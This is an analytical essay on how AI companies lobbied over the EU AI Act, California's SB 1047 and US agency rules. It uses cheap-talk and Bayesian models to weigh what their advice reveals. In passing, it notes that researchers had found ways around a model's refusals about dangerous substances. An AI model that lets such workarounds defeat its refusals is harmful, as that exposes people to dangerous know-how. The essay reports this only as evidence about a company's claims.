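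ChatGPT came out two months later, and general-purpose models became a central issue in the negotiations. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a separate category of "foundation models". Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose copyrighted training material, which was less than the high-risk label would have required. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. The text Parliament approved was its position for negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

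More than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter that month warning that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed their governments to oppose binding duties on the models themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products instead.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper. They wanted codes of conduct for foundation models "without an initial sanction regime", Euractiv (2023) reported. Signing a code would be voluntary, but it would bind the companies that signed, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The three governments objected to "un-tested norms" and wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI, not the technology, PYMNTS's *France,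 Germany and Italy forge common ground on AI regulation* reported. They did accept one duty for developers, which was to publish a model card describing how each model works and its limits. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government in protest.

The institutions reached a deal in December 2023. Under the enacted Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Probably few models besides GPT-4 had reached that level at the time. The Commission can fine a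 developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What they asked for and what they got

| Request | Enacted law | Match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk label if the provider rules out high-risk uses, assesses misuse and acts on it | No automatic high-risk label, but separate duties for all general-purpose models and more for the most powerful | Partial |
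| OpenAI: rely on labelling duties for realistic AI-generated text and images | Labelling duties, no high-risk label | Close |
| OpenAI: let providers make safety updates without a new assessment | Exempts only changes that the provider planned in its first assessment | Weak |
| OpenAI: in education and hiring, cover only systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | Both fields stay on the list, but systems that don't materially influence decisions can be exempt | Close |
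| OpenAI: let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | It can, under set conditions | Close |
| France, Germany and Italy: codes of conduct, no initial sanctions | Binding duties with fines; a code of practice helps companies show that they comply | Weak |
| France, Germany and Italy: model cards | Compulsory technical documentation | Close |

OpenAI did well on the clauses about high-risk uses. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil-liberties network, told Perrigo about the dropped amendment on realistic content. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, said that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The three governments got much less. Their main request was to avoid binding rules backed by sanctions, and the final Act included such rules.

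The documents show what OpenAI asked for, when it asked and which institutions it approached, but its effect on the law has to be inferred from how closely the text matches its requests. That inference can be weak. In the case of OpenAI's last request, the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, had proposed the power to remove uses in July 2022, two months before the white paper, and OpenAI merely welcomed the idea. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, so the same clauses might have changed without OpenAI. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of policymakers.

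The evidence on Mistral is weaker still. The French position resembled the company's, and France's former digital minister, Cédric O, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser. But a government may favour a domestic developer without any persuasion. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes governments as competitors that use regulation to promote national interests. Companies can capture such governments by sharing the gains from light rules, as technology firms did with jobs and exports in Ireland, though the paper adds that capture does not always happen. France could have wanted light rules to help Mistral, to further French economic plans, or because officials believed the company's arguments.

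### How much a biased adviser can tell

If officials did rely on a company's advice, how much of it should they have believed? *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard answer. In its model, an adviser knows something the decision-maker does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker, who knows which way the adviser leans, decides how to interpret it.

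In the AI case, only the company knows how strict a rule is best for the public, *s*. The regulator knows only that *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants a rule equal to *s*, while the company wants a rule equal to *s* − *b*, where *b* is its bias. Losses are squared distances, as in the earlier examples. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* uses the same preferences, except that its adviser wants more than the decision-maker does.

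Let *b* be 0.05. The regulator can't take the company's report of *s* at face value. If she did, a company that knew *s* was 0.60 would report 0.55 to get the rule it wanted. She would expect this and add 0.05 to every report. The company would then report 0.50, and so on, until the exact numbers were meaningless.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser, here the company, in effect divides the scale into blocks and reveals only which block the truth is in. The regulator then chooses the middle of that block as her best guess. The company can't tell a small lie, because any lie means claiming a different block, which may move the rule further than it wants.

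For a company to name its block truthfully, it must be equally willing to name either neighbouring block when its *s* lies exactly on a cut-off. If it preferred the lower block, it would also name that block when *s* was slightly higher, and the message would be false. The company wants a rule 0.05 below the cut-off when *s* is there, so that rule must lie halfway between the middles of the two blocks. This requires the upper block to be shorter than the lower one by 4*b*, or 0.20 here.

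If three blocks add up to 1 and each is 0.20 shorter than the one before, their lengths are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, so the cut-offs are at about 0.53 and 0.87.

| What the company says | What the regulator learns | Rule she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Light rules suffice" | *s* is between 0 and 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Moderate rules are needed" | *s* is between 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "Strict rules are needed" | *s* is between 0.87 and 1 | 0.93 |

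At the first cut-off, the company wants a rule of 0.48, which is equally far from 0.27 and 0.70. Four blocks would need lengths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and no block can have a negative length, so the regulator can believe at most three messages. She may believe fewer. If she ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, so she is right to ignore it.

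A company that wants light rules would like to say "light rules suffice" in almost any case, so the claim is vague, and the regulator learns only that *s* is in the lower half of the scale or just above it. "Strict rules are needed" is precise because the company would say it only if light rules were clearly too weak, even by its own standards.

A larger bias makes the advice less useful. At *b* = 0.10 only two messages remain, with a cut-off at 0.70. At *b* = 0.20 the cut-off is 0.90, so the company admits the need for stricter rules only in the most extreme tenth of cases. At *b* = 0.25 the cut-off reaches 1, so the upper block disappears and the regulator learns nothing at this bias or any larger one.

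Both sides gain when some advice is credible. Without any, the regulator would choose 0.50, and her average loss would be 0.083. With three messages, her average loss falls to 0.016, and the company's falls by the same amount. But she would do even better by letting a company with such a small bias write the rule. It would choose a rule 0.05 too light, or 0 if that is lower, and her average loss would be about 0.002. This is the strongest argument for the self-regulation that the three governments proposed, but it depends on the bias being small. With a bias of 0.40, her average loss from self-regulation would be about 0.12, more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the company.

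In these terms, OpenAI's statement about GPT-3 was a "light rules" message. Officials who thought the company was modestly biased could conclude that the strictest treatment was probably unnecessary, but not much more. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. That was closer to a "strict rules" message and should have been more informative, if the model applied. But he also said in London that month that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. A call for strict rules is informative only if the speaker expects the listener to act on it, and Congress was much further from passing an AI law than the EU was.

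The regulator in the model also knows *b*, while real officials have to guess it. A company that expects a strict rule to hurt its rivals more than itself may want a stricter rule than the public does, which would reverse the meaning of the messages.

Officials could check some of OpenAI's claims without trusting the company, so the logic of cheap talk doesn't apply to those claims. In the white paper, OpenAI pointed out that a provider would lose the French exemption if it had reasons to expect misuse, so the clause rewarded providers for not looking for such reasons. An official could judge that argument by reading the clause. Outsiders could test other claims. In March 2023 OpenAI told Commission officials that its models could be instructed to refuse requests about dangerous substances, and Perrigo notes that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

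### A second adviser

Officials also heard from groups that wanted stricter rules. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. The published version (2001) adds that the decision-maker may learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other.

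The benefit appears even without a debate. Suppose a safety group also knows *s* and wants a rule 0.05 stricter than the public does. The regulator asks the company only whether strict rules are needed, and separately asks the group only whether light rules would do. A "yes" from either is an admission against its own interest, so she can believe it. The company says yes when *s* is above 0.73 and the group when *s* is below 0.27. If both say no, she knows *s* lies in between. Her average loss is 0.012, about a quarter less than when the company alone could choose among three messages.

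If the second adviser is another company with the same bias, every block must still be 0.20 shorter than the one below it. The regulator can still believe three messages, so the second company adds no information. Hearing from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google may therefore have taught officials little more than hearing from one of them, at least on questions where all three knew the same facts and wanted the same thing.

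Two opposed advisers can also fail if both are too biased. "A cabinet of extremists is of no value," Krishna and Morgan write. In the exchange above, if both biases were 0.25 or more, neither adviser would ever admit anything the regulator could use. The results also depend on how the decision-maker uses the advice. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* presents a later model in which a second expert can help even with the same bias as the first, and the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones.

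Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know all the facts, which was hardly true in Brussels. Digital-rights groups could read the draft law as well as OpenAI could, but presumably had no access to the company's records of how customers misused GPT-3. An adviser without the relevant facts can correct a company's reasoning but not its factual claims. Advisers also can't rebut arguments they don't know about. OpenAI sent its white paper in September 2022, and the public first saw it in June 2023, days after Parliament's vote.

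### What news coverage can show

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regulatory capture across the industry. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies influence or evade regulation and searched 100 news stories for them. They took 25 stories from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters, from periods around the final negotiations on the Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two team members read each story separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

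They found 249 instances, 79 in the researchers' collection and 170 in the Reuters stories. Only 11 stories, all from Reuters, contained none. The ten most common mechanisms made up half of all instances and came from three of the study's five categories.

| Category | Examples | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse and epistemic influence | Playing down harms, funding research, officials adopting industry's framing | 55 of the 100 stories |
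| Elusion of law | Ignoring or misreading privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour law | Disregarding laws 17%, misinterpreting them 14% |
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions | Lobbying in 40% of the researchers' stories and 3% of Reuters' |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials moving to companies or owning shares in them | Job moves in 24% and 5% |
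| Market influence | Setting standards, organising small firms to oppose a rule | No mechanism among the ten most common |

The team also recorded how people justified such conduct. The most common claim, found in 16% of stories, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and competitiveness came up in 12%. Claims this general are close to pure cheap talk, since a company could make them about any rule.

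The counts measure what journalists reported and how the team classified it. Lobbying appeared about 13 times as often in the researchers' collection as in the Reuters sample, which suggests that the choice of stories strongly affects the totals. The classifications depended on the readers' judgement too. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 stories and had no mechanisms in common in 35. The categories are also broad. A company that violates copyright law has not necessarily influenced the people who write rules, and an official who repeats an industry argument may simply agree with it.

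News coverage can show that companies use a tactic and that several tactics occur together. It is poor evidence of what causes a law to change, because reporters rarely see the drafts or know what officials would have done otherwise. Quiet lobbying may never reach the news, and OpenAI's white paper went unreported for nine months. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not address causal effects on regulation, though they still call capture an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes a similar caution. Neither the companies nor other scholars seem to have published a detailed reply. Other researchers have studied technology lobbying through freedom-of-information requests and interviews with policy experts, which get closer to the decisions.

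### The Omnibus and the delay of high-risk duties

Companies kept pressing for changes after the Act became law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's main duties for two years. Some member governments and CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had also called for a pause. The Commission publicly refused. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for deregulation in October. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

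The Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and education by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies had asked for two years. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so the companies did not get the pause they had requested for those models.

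Industry asked for a delay and the EU granted one, partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk duties were late. Officials could see this for themselves. Consumer and civil-society groups campaigned to keep the Act intact, but they could not deny that the standards were missing. They could argue that companies shared responsibility, because industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over that work, but influence over the standards' content is not evidence that companies delayed them.

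## California's SB 1047: what lawmakers can learn from support and opposition

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it qualified support. A legislator who couldn't assess the bill herself might have tried to learn about it from who supported and opposed it. But she could only guess at each company's private valuation, which the regulator in the cheap-talk model knows.

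### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

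The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". That included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers to the state. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

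The bill did not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model, so it was less strict than a licensing rule. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

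### Who took which side

Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, wrote to Wiener in June. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

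Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long legal critique on 2 August. The firm argued that the bill would burden start-ups, expose their founders to criminal charges, favour closed models over open ones and violate the US Constitution by interfering with trade between states. It also disclosed its investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the dangers concern national security and federal agencies have the expertise. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". OpenAI did object to state bodies enforcing the bill, but it said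 little against the duties the bill would impose.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if legislators made all the changes it listed. Legislators made some of the changes. In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. Five days later, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill.

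Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were writing about versions of the bill that legislators changed substantially in mid-August, while OpenAI, Musk and, in its second letter, Anthropic were writing about the amended version.

### What Anthropic asked for

Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred if the developer's safety plan fell short of the bill's standards. Anthropic thought this was premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans and that the state punish them only for lacking a plan, lying about it or not following it, or for creating an imminent danger. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

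One weakness of this approach is that liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. A developer worth $20 billion loses no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs. The final text kept some of that enforcement.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
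| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent dangers | Penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek a court order over any violation | Partly |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included | Yes |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing state agency has some of its powers | Mostly |
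| Drop uniform prices for computing and model access | Dropped | Yes |
| Drop criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Dropped | Yes |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, with no 10% test | Mostly |
| Publish an edited plan instead of filing it with the state | Publish it and send the attorney general a copy | Partly |
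| Replace deletion of a model, as a legal remedy, with secure storage | Mentions neither | Partly |
| Ask less for exactly repeatable tests | Records must still allow others to repeat the tests | Largely not |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the plan | Also protects contractors, and reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
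| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exempt authorised military operations | Catch-all kept, no exemption | No |

Anthropic called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The evidence that its letter changed the text is better than the evidence about OpenAI's white paper in Brussels, because the bill's author, Wiener, confirmed it. He said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The changes can't all be credited to Anthropic, because other critics had asked for some of them too. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had also criticized the perjury clause.

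### Claims about jail and start-ups

The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, claiming that the bill could send developers "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was wrong even about the earlier text, which required a company to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have counted.

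Andreessen Horowitz made the claim more carefully, conceding that Wiener was "generally correct" about what perjury requires. But it pointed out that officers would have to swear to vague judgements, such as the size of the harms a model might cause, and might then fear prosecution for leaving out some remote danger. The objection was reasonable in early August, but the amendments removed its basis. The final text requires a signed statement without mentioning perjury, and gives the attorney general only civil powers.

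The claims about start-ups are harder to settle. The $100 million threshold refers to the computing cost of training one model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many start-ups had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. The firm also predicted that progress in computing would soon bring many start-ups under the law. But a model had to pass both the cost threshold and a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. A state agency could change the number of operations, but the $100 million could rise only with inflation, so the law would stop covering training runs of a given size once their cost fell below that threshold.

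The firm had a better case on fine-tuned models. The version of the bill it criticised set a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, but no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would cost about $30 million. Few start-ups could afford that in 2024, but the price would fall over time. Legislators then added a $10 million minimum, which largely answered this objection.

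Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". The firm misread the bill, which places duties on the "developer", defined as whoever trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. The June version, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), used nearly the same definition. A start-up that made small changes to a Llama model would have had no duties of its own.

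The bill made the original developer responsible for changes that others made to its model. Meta would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies of a covered Llama model did not cause critical harm, although it could not control who made them. If Meta had responded by keeping its models closed, start-ups that relied on them would have suffered even though the law would not have applied to them. The bill's text doesn't show whether Meta would have done this. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) also wrote to Wiener that they worried the bill would harm the open-source community. The danger was not immediate, because the Llama models that Meta released in July 2024 fell outside the bill, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

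### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave the size threshold as his main reason for vetoing the bill. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, since it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions while leaving out smaller systems that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

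Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were not the companies' main arguments. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the thresholds, but for covering too many models, while Newsom thought the bill covered too few. He contradicted OpenAI's central claim by rejecting the view that California had no role in national-security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lobbying may still have mattered more than his veto message suggests, since a governor chooses which reasons to publish. Newsom opened the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged a veto. He also convened a group of experts, whose report shaped the bill's successor, SB 53.

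### How much a yes or no reveals

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the bill is worth its costs to the public. A company that knows whether it is worth them announces its support or opposition. A share *q* of companies report truthfully, and the rest always oppose regulation, whatever its merits. The legislator can't tell which kind of company she is listening to.

Let *q* be 0.2 and imagine 100 companies. If the bill is worth its costs, the 20 truthful ones support it and 80 oppose it. If it isn't, all 100 oppose it. Opposition is therefore only slightly more common when the bill is bad, and after hearing it she should put the probability that the bill is worth its costs at 80/180, or 0.44. In general, by Bayes' rule, the probability after opposition is

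(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.8, the probability after opposition falls to 0.17, because most opponents are then truthful. After support, the probability is 1 for any *q* above zero, because only a truthful company would support the bill.

That last result is too strong for real life because truthful companies can be mistaken. If they judged correctly only 80% of the time, support would raise the probability to 0.8. She would still learn far more from support than from opposition.

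Now suppose that a share *r* of companies always support the bill because it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. With *q* and *r* both at 0.2, a worthwhile bill gets support from 40 companies in 100 and a bad one from 20. The probability after support is

(*q* + *r*) / (*q* + 2*r*)

which is 40/60, or 0.67. Opposition comes from 60 companies if the bill is good and 80 if it is bad, so after hearing it she is at 0.43.

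She can do better if she knows what a company stands to gain or lose:

| What the legislator knows (*q* = 0.2) | Probability after support | Probability after opposition |
|---|---|---|
| The bill costs this company money, so if untruthful it opposes | 1 | 0.44 |
| The bill benefits this company, so if untruthful it supports | 0.56 | 0 |
| Nothing about this company's interest (*r* = 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.43 |

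A lawmaker learns most from a company's statement when it goes against an interest she knows the company has. Such a statement would settle the question, while one in line with that interest tells her very little. If she doesn't know the company's interest, neither answer would settle the question, and she learns less on average. Measured by squared error, as in the earlier examples, her average loss before anyone speaks is 0.25. Hearing from a company with a known interest reduces it by 0.028, and hearing from one with an unknown interest reduces it by only 0.012.

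Counting the positions on SB 1047 would have told a lawmaker little about whether the bill was worth its costs. With *q* and *r* at 0.2, each supporter doubles the odds that it was, and each opponent multiplies them by 0.75. Two supporters and four opponents raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.56, even if she counts the qualified support as full support and treats the six positions as independent. To learn more, she would have to examine each position individually.

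### Six positions and their possible motives

OpenAI would have been subject to the bill, so it had an interest in opposing it, and its opposition reveals little about its motives. A self-interested company would also favour federal regulation if it expected Congress to do nothing. The federal bills OpenAI had endorsed would, according to its letter, support a government safety institute, research computing and education, none of which puts a safety duty on developers. But the company may have sincerely preferred one national rule, as Altman's call for federal licensing a year earlier suggests. Whether OpenAI would support a federal bill with the same duties, when that bill had a real chance of passing, would help distinguish between these explanations.

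Google also had a self-interested reason to oppose the bill, though perhaps a weaker one. It already had a written safety framework, so much of the paperwork would have cost it little, but a rich company is an attractive target for lawsuits. Google may also have sincerely believed that developers would leave California or withhold models. Predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said "everyone was going to leave California" over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that this didn't happen. Andreessen Horowitz countered that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the EU. Google's internal estimates of its compliance costs, and a record of where it launched products after a similar law took effect, would help show how much each motive mattered.

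Meta had more to lose than either of them because it gave its models away and would have remained responsible for other people's modifications. Commercial interest alone could explain its letter, but others without its stake in Llama also made its argument about open models. They included EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that open models help small companies compete. Their support makes the argument more credible, whatever Meta's motive. If Wiener had offered to exempt developers from responsibility for copies they didn't control, Meta's response would have shown whether that responsibility was its real objection.

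Meta also claimed that no accepted safety tests existed. Anthropic likewise wrote that best practices were still a matter of research, though it concluded that companies should write their own plans, not that the state should leave them alone. Legislators can put some trust in this point because the two companies agree on it despite drawing opposite conclusions. The lack of accepted tests is an argument only against prescribing particular tests, not against testing itself. Meta had itself voluntarily committed to testing its models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

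Improve the News reported in *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI* that employees of the three companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Many employees of such companies hold shares, so their support probably went against their financial interest. It should therefore count for more than their employers' opposition. However, the signers chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of their colleagues.

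Andreessen Horowitz's letter is what one would expect from an investor protecting its holdings, but an investor who works with founders every day may also understand their difficulties better than a legislator does. The August amendments tested whether the firm's objections were sincere. They removed the perjury clause, set a minimum cost for fine-tuning to be covered by the bill, and exempted safety plans and audit reports from public-records requests. Each change addressed a request or complaint the firm had made, so if it meant those objections, it should have softened its position at least a little. The firm could also have shown how much of the concern about start-ups was real by listing the portfolio companies that expected to spend $100 million on a single training run.

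Anthropic may have stood to gain from the costs SB 1047 would have imposed on its rivals, even though the bill would also have applied to its own models. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and it complained in its August letter that some companies still had none. Those companies would have had more to do to comply. Under the final text, courts would also have considered whether a developer's plan was better or worse than those of comparable developers, which would have helped a company that expected to have a good one. Anthropic's support is therefore weaker evidence for the bill than support from a company with nothing to gain.

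Anthropic's July letter raises the suspicion that the company used an offer of conditional support to weaken SB 1047 while appearing friendly to it. The Nation reported that the letter disappointed safety-focused groups, and noted that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. Several of the letter's requests, such as a longer deadline for reporting incidents, would have made compliance easier for Anthropic without an obvious benefit to the public.

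Two facts suggest that Anthropic's support was more sincere. It asked for developers to share liability after a catastrophe, which could have been very expensive for Anthropic itself. It also mildly supported a bill that met only about half of its requests, though its earlier letter had left it free to stay silent. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort, which is harsher than anything in its letter to Newsom. The best evidence would be Anthropic's own forecast, from before July 2024, of what the bill would cost it and its competitors. A forecast of a net loss would strongly suggest that its support was sincere.

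Musk's motives for supporting the bill are the hardest to determine. It would have covered xAI's next large models, and a young company has fewer people to handle compliance. But he was suing OpenAI and may have welcomed anything that slowed it down. In 2017, six years before he founded xAI, Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI needed regulation, so a wish to hold back xAI's competitors can't explain that statement. His support in 2024 is therefore more likely to have been sincere, but the earlier statement doesn't prove it, because a person's reasons for holding an opinion can change once it becomes profitable. xAI's conduct would be better evidence, such as whether it published a detailed safety plan before any law required one.

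## Comments to US agencies: evidence offered and evidence withheld

AI companies use public comments to US federal agencies to argue for or against draft rules, much as they did in their letters on SB 1047. They can also submit evidence that officials can check, such as test results. Officials may learn more from this than from a statement of support or opposition. But each company chooses what to submit and can withhold unfavourable results. Researchers have counted the evidence that commenters offered, but there is no such record of what companies withheld. Officials can sometimes infer it from a company's silence.

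### Why agencies depend on companies

Congress often writes broad laws and leaves the details to agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish its proposed rule, accept comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information to gather facts and opinions, and these need not lead to a rule.

An agency has to consider comments but doesn't have to follow them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments they reject so that they can defend the rule in court. Facts may influence agencies more than opinions do. The paper also cites a survey of 115 former officials of the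 Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Frontier developers have data that an agency would struggle to collect itself, such as test results for unreleased models and records of how customers misuse released ones. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) argues that an agency with too little expertise or staff may rely on the industry's advice and so, in effect, hand the industry its rule-making power.

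The industry can also make a strict rule unpleasant to pursue. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an agency proposes a rule, and the industry then spends money on analyses, testimony or lawsuits to weaken it. The agency dislikes this struggle and anticipates it when drafting. Suppose the agency wants a strictness of 0.6 and the industry wants 0. If lobbying is moderately expensive for the industry and the struggle is moderately unpleasant for the agency, the agency might propose 0.8 and the industry would push that down by 0.4, to 0.4. If the struggle were three times as unpleasant for the agency, it would propose 0, and the industry would not need to lobby. A lack of industry comments can therefore be a sign of influence. This result assumes that the industry's comments only exert pressure and give the agency no new information.

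### What commenters cited

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that agencies receive in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

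The search returned 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also dropped supplementary attachments and mass-campaign letters, such as near-identical copyright complaints from an animation artist and the owner of a small animation firm. This left 2,664 comments.

A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. When tested on 101 comments that the team had annotated by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and up to a fifth of what it extracted did not match the team's annotations. Of the resulting 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources. The team sorted the commenters into six types and compared each with businesses, allowing for comment length.

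| Citations relative to businesses (= 1) | All sources | Websites | Research | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.52* | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.63* | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

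(An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.)

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses relied mainly on websites and cited research articles 83% less often than websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate but cited barely more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case.

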